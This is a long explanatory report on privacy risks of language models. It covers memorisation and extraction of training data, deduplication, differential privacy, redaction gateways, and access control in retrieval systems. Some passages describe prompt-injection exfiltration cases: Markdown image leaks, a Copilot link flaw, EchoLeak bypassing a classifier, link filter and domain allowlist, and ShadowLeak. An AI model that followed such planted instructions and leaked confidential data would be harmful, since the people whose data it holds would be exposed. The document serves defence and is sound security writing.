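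A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages the models completed by 19 percentage points. The models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, and did better as the number of copies grew. They also did better with longer prompts. The largest model completed 33% of passages after seeing 50 tokens of the original, and 65% after 450.

To test whether bigger models were just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6%, mostly predictable text such as number sequences, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of GPT-Neo's correct completions came from memory.

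These percentages are much higher than for ordinary training text, because Carlini and colleagues deliberately included many repeated passages in the sample. From a random sample, they estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of The Pile.

The effect of size doesn't carry over from one model family to another. Meta's OPT models were trained on data that partly overlaps with The Pile, but the 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced less of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. This could mean that careful data preparation greatly reduces memorisation, or just that the two datasets differed. Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they didn't have OPT's training data.

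An outsider is unlikely to have the first 450 tokens of a discharge letter, but an insurer that has the first page might be able to extract the second from the hospital's model. The hospital team has every letter, so it can test for this more thoroughly than any outsider could.

### A chat model that looked safe

Models trained further to act as helpful assistants, which are the ones most people use, seemed to leak much less of their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) first tried simple methods on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. Only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to 50-token passages that also appeared in a 9-terabyte collection of web text, compared with 0.85% for a closely related model without the chat training.

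The researchers then found a way to make the model stop behaving like an assistant. For $200 in fees, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included poems, code, a bitcoin address, and personal details of dozens of people. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal data such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays, and found memorised examples in 16.9%. That figure comes from an attack, so it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see such details.

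The chat training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 passages the model had already recited and gave it the beginning of each. It completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while a related model completed 75%. An auditor who tested only the chat version with ordinary prompts would have approved a model that had memorised other people's text. The hospital team should therefore test for memorisation before training its model to refuse requests, and should not treat refusals as evidence that the letters are gone.

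The attack worked only on gpt-3.5-turbo. Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before they published it. The data they extracted probably came from the model's original training on web text, so the experiment can't show how much a model would leak of a company's own documents after being fine-tuned on them.

### Deleting the repeats

Models mostly memorise text that appears often in their training data, so an obvious remedy is to remove the repeats. Many web datasets already excluded identical pages, but the same paragraph could still appear on thousands of different pages. To find repeated passages, a program lists every position in the dataset and sorts the list by the text that follows each position. This puts identical passages next to each other in the list, and the program can then delete the repeats.

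Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, showed why removing repeated text should reduce how much training data a model reproduces. On average, a passage that occurred ten times in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. They then compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on a version without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. In a million generated texts, the first model reproduced 1,427,212 different passages from its training data and the second reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

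*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that removing repeats to reduce memorisation doesn't make a model's predictions worse and sometimes improves them. It also reports faster training, because the dataset is smaller.

Other tests found smaller benefits. Carlini and colleagues found that deduplication cut the memorised share of passages with fewer than 35 copies from 3.6% to 1.2%, but it didn't help with passages that had more than about 100 copies. They suspect that the search for duplicates had missed some. Nasr and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, one of which was trained on deduplicated data. They extracted about 1.3 million passages from each version, and they blame the lack of improvement on the coarse deduplication method Pythia's developers had used. The benefit therefore probably depends a lot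 on how thorough the search for duplicates is.

Deduplication would also miss much of what the hospital cares about. It would catch a medical history that a doctor had pasted from one letter into the next. But five separately written letters about one patient all repeat the patient's name and illness, and they may not share even one 50-token passage.

### Noise in every training step

A differentially private training method limits the effect of each record, including one that occurs only once. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, had published such a method before anyone planted a canary. They could have added noise to the finished weights, but nobody knows how far one record can shift those, so the noise would have to cover the worst case and would ruin the model. They added it during training instead. Their method is called DP-SGD, for differentially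 private stochastic gradient descent, and it repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. Pick a random group of training records, here letters.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each letter. A gradient has one number per weight and shows how changing that weight would affect the model's error on the letter. Ordinary training only needs the average for the group.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length is more than a fixed limit C, shrink it to C.
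4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise, and divide by the size of the group.
5. Change the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
6. Add the privacy cost of this step to the running total, and stop when the total reaches the budget.

For a group of L letters, where gᵢ is the gradient of letter i, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)}, \qquad \tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

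The last term is noise with a standard deviation of σC on every weight. In a model with only two weights, where C is 1 and σ is 4, a letter about a very unusual patient might have the gradient (3, 4). Its length is 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The noise on each weight is typically around 4, which hides that contribution. But if 600 letters in the group all end with the same polite formula, their gradients for it point the same way and can add up to a length of 600, so the noise hardly matters. The model can therefore learn how doctors write while learning very little from any one letter.

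Step 6 is called privacy accounting. The version of differential privacy used here has a second parameter, δ (delta), a small probability that the limit set by ε fails. Simply adding up the privacy loss from thousands of steps would give a total too high to be useful. Abadi and colleagues developed a tighter calculation that accounts for the exact shape of the noise and the small random part of the data used in each step. For 10,000 steps that each use 1% of the data, with σ at 4 and δ at 0.00001, it gives a guaranteed ε of 1.26, compared with 9.34 under the best earlier method. For the same training, this lowers the guaranteed limit on how much one record can change the odds of any result from a factor of about 11,000 to 3.5.

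The guarantee holds even against someone who steals the weights, but the model becomes less accurate. On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 97% at an ε of 8, and to 90% at an ε of 0.5. On a harder test with small colour photographs, it fell from about 80% to 73% at an ε of 8, and to 67% at an ε of 2.

When Carlini and colleagues trained their small text model with DP-SGD, the canary's exposure fell from 31 to between 1 and about 3, and they could no longer extract it. This was true even with so little noise that ε was a billion, which guarantees nothing. At that setting, the model's error on new text rose from 1.17 to 1.26, and at an ε of 0.65 it rose to 1.69. Training also took 10 to 100 times as long. One canary can't represent every record that a determined attacker might look for, so the result doesn't show that a little noise is enough.

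### Scrubbing compared with differential privacy

A team that fine-tunes a model could remove names from the data first, use differential privacy, or do both. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) compared these options by fine-tuning versions of GPT-2 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, Enron emails, and online reviews of healthcare facilities. To scrub the text, they used software to tag names, places, dates and other personal data, then replaced everything it tagged with a blank marker. The differentially private models had an ε of 8.

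They tried several attacks. In one, the attacker knows nothing about the training text and simply collects personal data from the model's output. In others, the attacker has a sentence with a name blanked out and tries to restore it, either freely or by choosing from 100 candidates. They also tested whether an attacker could tell that a given sentence had been in the training data. These are the results for the court cases and a model with 774 million parameters:

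| Measure | No protection | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Blanked name restored | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Right name chosen from 100 | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Recognising training sentences (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity on new text (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Scrubbing stopped the leaks of names, but an attacker could still often tell which sentences the model had been trained on. Differential privacy prevented that, but the model still leaked some names. When both were used, every attack did about as well as guessing, which for a choice among 100 names means being right 1% of the time.

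Scrubbing clearly reduced the model's quality, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 9 to 16. Part of this loss may not matter. When Lukas and colleagues masked the personal data that the unprotected model generated, its perplexity rose to 14, which suggests that much of the loss came from no longer predicting names. Adding differential privacy to scrubbed text made no visible difference to perplexity.

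The zeros in the table probably understate the leakage, however, because Lukas and colleagues used the same software to scrub the training text and to look for leaks. A name the software missed while scrubbing could leak without being counted. They describe their figures as a lower bound, and cite a tagger for clinical text that found 97% of names and 80% of care unit numbers. If the hospital's 14,000 letters contain ten names each, a tagger that misses 3% would leave about 4,200 names in the training data.

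Their blank markers also removed more information than the hospital's stand-ins do. A stand-in such as P-4821 refers to the same patient in every letter, so an attacker can combine facts about P-4821 from many sentences until only one person fits.

Repetition again made leaks more likely, and a name that occurred twice as often in the training text leaked about twice as often. Lukas and colleagues found that names that occurred only once sometimes leaked from models trained without differential privacy, but they saw none leak from models trained with it.

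### Whose data is it?

Differential privacy protects the people who contribute records, who may not be the people the records are about. Lukas and colleagues give the example of a small group in which several members write that Jane Doe has cancer. Differential privacy can hide whether any one of them contributed to the training data, but the model may still learn the diagnosis because it appears in several records. Lukas and colleagues still consider protecting contributors a reasonable substitute in practice, since people don't usually share sensitive facts widely.

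*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), by Hannah Brown and colleagues, makes a more basic objection. People share information in a particular context and expect it to stay there. A model would therefore preserve privacy only if it could not reveal anyone's information, or let others infer it, outside the context that person expected. No rule about records can guarantee this, because the same sentence may be fine in one setting and harmful in another.

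GPT-2 had already produced text that could hurt someone without revealing a secret. Carlini and colleagues extracted contact details that their owner had posted on the public web for a software project, but a chatbot could give them to anyone for any reason. In another output, GPT-2 described a real murder and attributed it to someone who had died in an unrelated shooting.

The hospital would face this problem when deciding what differential privacy should protect. Protecting each letter separately would not be enough for patients who have several. If the hospital protected each patient instead, one woman's breast cancer might still appear as family history in her two daughters' letters. It could try to protect whole families, but it doesn't know who is related to whom, and larger groups need more noise.

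*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* concludes that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly intended for the public. That would rule out the hospital's model, which seems too strict. A doctor writes a discharge letter for the patient's next doctor, and a model that helps the same hospital write such letters stays fairly close to that purpose. But the model has no information about which doctor is treating which patient, so the hospital also has to decide who may use it. The safest choice is to give access only to people who could have opened the original letters.

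## 2023 to mid-2025: chat assistants receive company data and tools

A company can lose control of its data without training a model. When an employee pastes a document into ChatGPT, the whole text goes to OpenAI. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made this possible for anyone with a browser. Over the next two years, companies also connected assistants to their email and files, so text began to reach the models without anyone pasting it.

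### Samsung's source code

Korean media reported in March 2023 that a Samsung engineer had uploaded confidential source code to ChatGPT to get help with a faulty database, according to Fortune (2023). *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reports three cases of misuse in Device Solutions, the division that makes Samsung's chips. At the start of May, Samsung banned AI chatbots on the computers, tablets and phones it owned. It threatened in an internal memo to dismiss offenders, according to *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023).

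The memo's reasons, according to The Japan Times (2023), were that data sent to a chatbot is stored on another company's servers, where Samsung can't easily retrieve or delete it, and that the data could be shown to other users. In a staff survey the month before, 65% of respondents had also called such services a security risk.

The first reason was stronger, because the copy existed as soon as the engineer pressed enter. The second depended on OpenAI training a later model on the code, which could have happened because OpenAI said at the time that it trained its models on what users typed. But models mostly memorise text that appears many times, so a stranger was unlikely to receive a file that one engineer had pasted once.

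### Bans, contracts and filters

Several companies took similar steps to Samsung. Amazon had warned employees in January against uploading confidential material, Apple restricted ChatGPT, and JPMorgan and Bank of America reportedly banned it. A ban is quick to announce, but employees lose a useful tool, and some will use it anyway on their own phones. Samsung was also reportedly building its own tools for translation, summaries and programming, which would keep its data in house, as the hospital in Erlangen did.

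A company can let employees keep using an outside tool by signing a contract with the provider. The company typically asks the provider not to train on its data and to delete it after a set time. OWASP (2023) advised companies to check suppliers' terms for these protections, and warned that a supplier could later change its terms so that customers had to opt out of training. Uzor, Al-Qudah and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Your Conversations*, point out that opting out of training gives limited protection. The provider may still keep the text, and a dishonest employee or a hacker could then get it, or a court could order the provider to hand it over. Quick deletion reduces that risk, though the customer usually has to trust the provider to do it.

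A filter between the user and the model can remove sensitive details before they reach the provider, so the company doesn't have to trust the provider with them. Uzor and colleagues built one using a small model on the user's own computer, which rewords each question without the personal details and passes it to ChatGPT. They chose rewording over placeholders, which can leave confusing gaps in a conversation. In early tests, the small models sometimes added unrequested details until the researchers instructed them to be brief. An invented detail in a medical question could change the answer. Rewording also can't be undone, which is a problem for an agent that later needs the real name or address.

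### How a redaction gateway works

A redaction gateway keeps the real values so that it can put them back. It is a program on the company's own network, and every prompt passes through it on the way out:

1. Pattern matching finds values with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, insurance numbers and many API keys.
2. Named-entity recognition finds names, places and other values without a fixed format. A small model reads the text and labels each stretch it recognises, for example as a person or an organisation.
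3. The gateway replaces each value with a placeholder such as PERSON_1 and saves the pair in a local table. If the value appears again, it gets the same placeholder.
4. The gateway sends the altered text to the outside model.
5. When the answer comes back, the gateway looks up each placeholder in the table and restores the real value.

Many long numbers look alike, so the first step often includes a checksum. A German health insurance number has a letter, eight digits and a check digit calculated from the rest. For A12345678, the program turns the A into 01, which gives the digits 0 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8. It then doubles every second digit and adds the digits of any two-digit result. This gives 0 2 1 4 3 8 5 3 7 7, which adds up to 40. The last digit of the total, 0, is the check digit, so A123456780 is valid.

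Only about one in ten random strings of this format would pass the checksum, so it prevents most false alarms. But a real number with a typing error also fails, and a gateway that relied only on the checksum would send that number out with nine of its ten characters correct.

Suppose the hospital's script for converting dates crashes on one letter, and the coding agent opens the letter to find out why:

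> Maria Keller, born 14.3.61, insurance number A123456780. Admitted 3 May 2024 with pneumonia. Mrs Keller has had Parkinson's disease since 2019 and lives with her daughter, Anna Keller. Discharged 12 May 2024.

A simple gateway might send this to the outside company:

> PERSON_1, born DATE_1, insurance number ID_1. Admitted DATE_2 with pneumonia. PERSON_2 has had PERSON_3's disease since DATE_3 and lives with her daughter, PERSON_4. Discharged DATE_4.

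The model can't find the bug because the gateway has hidden the two-digit year that caused the crash. It also can't work out the patient's age or that she stayed for nine days. The gateway has treated "Maria Keller" and "Mrs Keller" as two patients because the strings are different. It has also mistaken "Parkinson" for a person's name and hidden the diagnosis.

The team can fix some of this. If the gateway shifts every date in the letter by the same secret number of days and keeps the original format, the text sent to the model still shows both the length of the stay and the odd year. A list of diseases named after people would preserve the diagnosis. The names are harder to fix, because a gateway that treated every Keller as the same person would confuse the daughter with the patient.

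Restoration matters most when the model issues a command. Suppose it responds with a command to search the other letters for PERSON_1. The gateway replaces the placeholder with Maria Keller's name before the agent's program runs the command, so the search works even though the outside company never received her name. The search results must also pass through the gateway before they go to the model. If the model had shortened the placeholder to "P1", the gateway could not have matched it to her name.

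Even a perfect gateway leaves the medical details in place, and their combination may still match only one patient. A gateway could have removed passwords from Samsung's source code, but this wouldn't have helped much because the code itself was secret.

### PrivacyGuard

*PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) deals with the Keller problem in agents that operate a phone by sending screenshots to a model in the cloud. An address may run across two lines on one screen and appear shortened on the next. AbI, an earlier system, gives each value a placeholder and allows for small errors in reading the screen, but it can't reliably link a fragment of an address to the whole.

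PrivacyGuard, published in October 2026, joins the fragments, splits the address into parts such as street and city, and stores them on the phone as one entry. The cloud model can request only the city of address 2, and the phone fills in "New York" without sending it off the device.

Yuan and Li tested how much of an address each system removed, using 7,800 variants of 240 invented addresses. The variants included abbreviations, missing parts and reading errors. The second system in the table combines Presidio, a tool that detects personal data, with GLiNER, a model for named-entity recognition.

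| System | Address characters left visible, English | Address characters left visible, Chinese | Addresses fully covered, English | Addresses fully covered, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbI | 50.9% | 89.2% | 34.5% | 9.9% |
| GLiNER with Presidio | 5.4% | 1.1% | 62.5% | 65.7% |
| PrivacyGuard | 4.3% | 0.7% | 89.8% | 95.7% |

PrivacyGuard looks far better than AbI. The existing tools left almost as few characters visible as PrivacyGuard did, but they more often missed a small piece of an address, which could be the flat number. Even PrivacyGuard left at least part of about one in ten English addresses visible.

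A harder test covered names, phone numbers and other personal data over five rounds of instructions and screenshots. Two language models read or reconstructed at least part of 21 to 22% of the protected English values and 12 to 14% of the Chinese ones from everything that had left the phone. The comparable figures for AbI were 33 to 35% for English and 70 to 72% for Chinese. This is a large improvement, but a provider that kept the uploads could still learn a good deal.

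PrivacyGuard didn't make the agent much worse at ordinary phone tasks. On 138 of them, success rates were between 3.6 percentage points lower and 2.2 points higher than with no protection, depending on the model. Tasks that required a hidden value were harder. One model completed 17 of 30 such runs, compared with 8 when the system could only reuse placeholders for identical values, and another completed 20, compared with 7.

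Linking different forms of a value also creates a new kind of error, in which a mention is linked to the wrong entry. PrivacyGuard did this with 714 of 6,000 mentions in a test with deliberately ambiguous cases. In a hospital, such an error could attach one patient's details to another patient. The hospital team would need to test any such system on its own German letters, because results on invented addresses on phone screens are weak evidence of how well it would handle names in a doctor's prose.

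### Letting an assistant read company documents

Companies soon wanted assistants to answer questions from internal documents. They could fine-tune a model on the documents, but it might memorise them, and its weights don't record who is allowed to read each one. Retrieval-augmented generation avoids these problems by leaving the documents outside the model and adding relevant passages to the prompt when someone asks a question.

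The system first cuts each document into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words. Another model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, the system computes an embedding for the question, finds the chunks with the closest embeddings, and puts their text into the prompt. If the hospital deletes a letter and its chunks, later answers can't draw on it.

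The program that builds this index usually needs an account that can open every document. If the system also answers questions through that account, a receptionist could ask which patients have HIV and get a list. In 2023, OWASP gave a similar example of a plugin that reads one user's documents through an account with access to everyone's files.

The system should therefore check the user's permissions before any text enters the prompt. Once the text is there, only the model's instructions keep it from the user, and the model may not follow them. A filter on the answer would have to trace each sentence of a summary to the letter it came from, which is often impossible.

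Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* recommends attaching a list of permitted users or groups to each chunk and removing chunks the user may not read before ranking the rest. If the system instead picks the ten closest chunks first and a receptionist may read only two of them, the answer relies on those two, even if the index holds other useful chunks she could have read. The lists also have to stay up to date, or a doctor who moved to another ward last month may still get answers about the old ward.

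Embeddings need protection too. In an article produced with OWASP, SC Media warns that when several customers share an index, an attacker may be able to infer things about other customers' documents even if everyone has to log in.

Permission checks stop people from reading documents they aren't allowed to see, but they don't stop prompt injection, because employees are allowed to read emails that strangers send them. If the assistant retrieves such an email along with confidential files, the stranger's instructions end up in the same prompt as the company's secrets.

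### Leaks through links and images

An attacker then needs a way to get the data out. Early chat assistants often had no tool for sending data, but the page that displayed their answers could send it by loading an image. Many assistants format answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, which the page converts for display. To show an image, the user's browser requests it from the server named in the image's address. That address can contain extra text, which the server's owner can read.

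If planted instructions get the model to write a patient's diagnosis into the address of an image on the attacker's server, the user's browser sends the diagnosis to that server as soon as the answer appears. Willison calls this Markdown exfiltration. OWASP described it in 2023 using the example of a user asking for a summary of a web page. The page contains an instruction to insert an image whose address includes a summary of the user's conversation. A firewall around the model wouldn't detect the leak, because the request comes from the user's browser.

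Links can carry data in the same way, but someone has to click them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, that researchers reported in February 2024. A malicious email could make the assistant search the user's inbox and put what it found in a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a similar flaw in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links.

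### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a more serious flaw in Copilot, which needed no click. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how it worked. An attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, retrieval added the email to the prompt, and the instructions made the model put internal data into an image address. The employee's browser then loaded the image, which sent the data to the attacker. Copilot could only read what the employee could read, so the permission checks had worked as intended.

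Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May, and Aim Security published it on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI system in live use. That is a strong claim, because researchers demonstrated the attack and no criminal is known to have used it. Willison (2025) calls it an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. It still deserved attention, because a single email was enough to carry it out even though Microsoft had already built defences against this kind of attack.

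The three defences were a classifier that looked for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links, and an allowlist of domains from which the page could load images. The researchers got past all three. The allowlist failed because a permitted Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request. This resembles server-side request forgery because a trusted server passed on a request that the browser would have blocked.

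The most dependable remedies restrict what the page displays and loads. tianpan.co (2026) recommends removing images from any server that isn't on an allowlist, and blocking outside content by default with a content security policy, which limits where the browser may load a page's content from. Google goes further with Gemini, whose filter "identifies external image URLs and will not render them", according to a statement that the security company Checkmarx quotes. These rules work however the attacker words the email, whereas a classifier has to recognise each new wording. Users lose some pictures and working links, which seems acceptable for an assistant that reads confidential letters. The EchoLeak allowlist also shows that a team must check what each permitted server will do with a request.

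A company can also keep outside text away from confidential text. Microsoft's fixes reportedly included an option to stop Copilot from using external messages, though Copilot then can't answer questions about those messages. Microsoft (2025) describes combining measures such as marking untrusted text, asking for the user's consent and blocking known leak routes with fixed rules.

The problem continued into 2026. In June, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) reported SearchLeak, another flaw in Copilot, which could expose emails, files and login codes. The victim had to click a link, but it led to a Microsoft domain, so filters for suspicious addresses might not catch it.

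Browser rules also don't help when the assistant can visit websites itself. In an attack called ShadowLeak, an email contained hidden instructions for ChatGPT's research agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and send it to the attacker's address. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might not have recorded it.

### What OWASP recommends

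OWASP published its first list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models in 2023, with contributions from nearly 500 experts. Prompt injection ranked first and disclosure of sensitive information sixth. OWASP recommended guarding against disclosure by removing sensitive content before training, letting users opt out of training, and strictly limiting access to outside data sources. It also advised against training a model on documents that only the most privileged users may read if other people will use the model.

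OWASP had already said there was no foolproof way to prevent prompt injection within the model. It advised developers to treat the model as an untrusted user, give it only the access it needs, and have a person approve actions such as sending or deleting emails. It also advised against open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command, when a narrower tool would do. Defending against EchoLeak didn't require new principles, since most of the relevant advice was almost two years old.

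Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* reports that sensitive information disclosure rose to second place in the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications. OWASP then recommended tokenisation and pattern matching to redact confidential content before processing. RAND's control II.DPPC-2 uses nearly the same words, so it is probably based on that recommendation.

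The current edition, which OWASP (2026) released in August 2026, also uses recorded incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639. Practitioners' votes still count for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. These databases mainly record product flaws, so they probably miss many cases like Samsung's, in which an employee used a working product unwisely.

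The top two risks stayed the same, and excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, but the entry now explicitly covers pages that automatically load outside content, the route EchoLeak used. OWASP also tells developers to assume that users can discover hidden instructions, so those instructions should not contain passwords or keys.

The advice to restrict a model's access to network resources, internal services and APIs now appears under unbounded consumption, a risk that mostly concerns runaway costs. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the advice is meant to make it harder for an attacker to send data out, which makes it more relevant to the hospital's problem than the entry's title suggests.

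OWASP's general advice is blunter than it was in 2023: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." It tells developers to instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. OWASP also has a separate list for agents, first published in December 2025. The hospital team needs both the general advice and the agent list, because its letter-writing model only produces text, while its coding agent can run commands.

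## 2025 and 2026: language models as sanitisers and as re-identifiers

The redaction gateway that mislabelled "Parkinson" as a patient relied on patterns and a small tagger. A language model uses more of the surrounding text, so it can usually tell a disease from a person. It can also recognise sensitive details that follow no pattern, such as "the only midwife on the island". But someone can use the same ability to undo the sanitising, by having a model read a sanitised letter, work out the patient's likely age, job and home town, and search the web for a match.

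### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds personal data and secrets in text. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, so it can run on a laptop. The hospital could therefore use it without sending its letters to anyone else.

OpenAI (2026) built its filter by replacing the last layer of a small text-generating model, so that it labels existing tokens instead of predicting new ones. Each label marks a token as part of a private person's name, address, email address, phone number, web address, date, account number or secret, or as none of these. The filter uses the words on both sides of a token, whereas a text generator can use only those before it. A final step chooses the most plausible series of labels for the whole text, so the filter is less likely to mask only "Maria" in "Maria Keller".

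Recall is the share of the personal data in a text that such a tool finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are personal data. On a large set of invented texts in six languages, Privacy Filter had a recall of 98% and a precision of 94%. On invented medical consultations and legal questions, its recall was 80% and its precision only 41%. Precision was low partly because the test counts only details about the person asking the question as private, so details the filter finds about anyone else count as errors. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filter on a tenth of that test's training examples, both figures rose to 96%. The hospital team would probably need to fine-tune it too, using letters the team has labelled by hand.

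The filter depends heavily on context. In simple English test sentences, its recall for phone numbers was 92% when the sentence introduced the number ("this is my home landline"), 57% when the explanation came afterwards, and 32% when the number stood alone. For addresses, recall was only 41% even with an introduction. None of the filter's eight categories covers a diagnosis or a job. OpenAI warns that the filter may miss initials, unusual names and regional naming habits, and that it does not guarantee anonymity. OpenAI also recommends keeping human review for sensitive work such as medicine.

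### One miss is enough

A recall of 98% sounds safe, but a letter contains many identifiers, and one that remains may be enough to name the patient. Suppose a letter has ten identifiers, and the filter finds each with a probability of 98%, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, so the chance that at least one remains is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

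| Recall per identifier | Letters with at least one identifier left | Out of 14,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | about 9,100 |
| 98% | 18% | about 2,600 |
| 99% | 10% | about 1,300 |
| 99.9% | 1% | about 140 |

Real misses aren't independent. A filter that doesn't recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time it occurs in a letter. At 98% recall, if the misses were concentrated in as few letters as possible, only 2% of letters would be affected, but the patients in those letters would have no protection. If no letter had more than one miss, 20% of letters would be affected. In both cases, the filter would miss about 2,800 identifiers in total.

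OpenAI's 98% is also measured per token, and a name usually has several tokens. A filter that catches "Maria" but misses "Keller" gets credit for the first name, although the surname is what identifies her. The hospital should therefore measure recall per identifier, and then count the letters that have no identifiers left.

### Privasis and the whole-record test

Training a sanitiser requires many private documents with the sensitive parts marked, but nobody can publish real ones. In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) therefore had language models invent the documents. For each one, a model made up a person, a document type and a background story, wrote the text, and then revised it up to three times. The resulting 1.4 million records contain 55 million labelled details. About a fifth of the records concern health.

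Kim and colleagues then trained small models to follow instructions about what to remove or make less specific, such as "leave out the clinic's address but keep the city" or "turn the exact date into early March". To produce training examples, a larger model split each record into short pieces, found every piece that mentioned a given detail, and applied the same instruction to all of them, so that a date didn't become "early March" in one paragraph and "spring" in the next. The models have 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, small enough to run locally.

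Their test looks for three kinds of leak. Suppose the instruction is to remove the patient's employer, "Erlangen Fire Station".

- A direct leak means that these exact words are still in the text.
- An inference leak means that the words are gone, but a second model can still guess them exactly, perhaps because the letter mentions driving a fire engine in Erlangen.
- A proximity leak means that the second model's guess isn't exact, but is at least as close to the truth as its guess from the original letter. "The Erlangen fire brigade" might count.

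A record passes only if none of the listed details leaks in any of these ways and every detail the model was told to keep is still there. Without the last condition, a model could get a perfect score by returning an empty page.

| Model | Details removed, easier set | Records passed, easier set | Details removed, harder set | Records passed, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 91.5% | 70.3% | 80.2% | 11.7% |
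| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 90.2% | 70.1% | 78.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, no special training | 75.7% | 53.7% | 62.2% | 5.7% |
| The same model after Privasis training | 86.6% | 72.5% | 73.3% | 12.4% |
| Privasis model, 0.6 billion parameters | 81.6% | 68.0% | 68.1% | 9.3% |

The gap between details and records is the same arithmetic as before. On the easier set, GPT-5 removed 90% of the details but all of them in only 74% of records. Independent misses would give 73% for three details per record, and the instructions name 2.9 things on average. (Some of those are whole groups of details, so the match is rough.)

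The trained 4-billion-parameter model came first on the easier set because it did less damage to the text it was supposed to keep, although it removed fewer details than o3 or GPT-5. The comparison may favour it, since the easier set consists of records that the researchers' own method had handled perfectly, and the model learned from that method's output. But on a separate set of examples that people had rewritten, it leaked 10% of the time, the same rate as a model trained on that set. Newer large models may do better than o3 and GPT-5, but the hospital could not send them raw letters anyway.

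Most of the failures were direct leaks, including 67% of GPT-5's and 65% of the trained model's. The hospital can check for these without a language model, because it already knows whom each letter describes. A short program can search each sanitised letter for the patient's name, birth date and insurance number, taken from the record system. It would miss misspelt names and relatives, but it costs almost nothing.

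### What a fine-tuned model still remembers

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Supervised Finetuned Models*, measured how much personal data a model retains from fine-tuning. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit and added invented people with names, birth dates and email addresses. They also added tasks that use these details, such as writing to the patient's doctor. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on this data. Because the people are invented, the model could only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data.

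The attacker knows something about a person and asks the fine-tuned model to complete a sentence such as "The email of Tonya Ramos is". The attacker then collects the model's 100 most likely answers. The search keeps some less likely beginnings for a while because they can lead to more likely full answers. In a birthday, for example, "12/1" may look more likely than "12/3", even though "12/31" ends up more likely than "12/11".

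| What the attacker knows | What the attacker wants | Right within 100 guesses, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Email address | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Name | Birth date | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Name and the training text with personal data masked | Birth date | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Summary of symptoms | Name | 0.7% | 1.4% |

These are the medical results. Email addresses are easy to guess because many contain the owner's name, which explains the 5.3% before any fine-tuning. The model's first guess was right only 1.4% of the time, so the attack works best for someone who can check guesses, for instance by emailing all 100 addresses. Using an illness to find a name barely worked.

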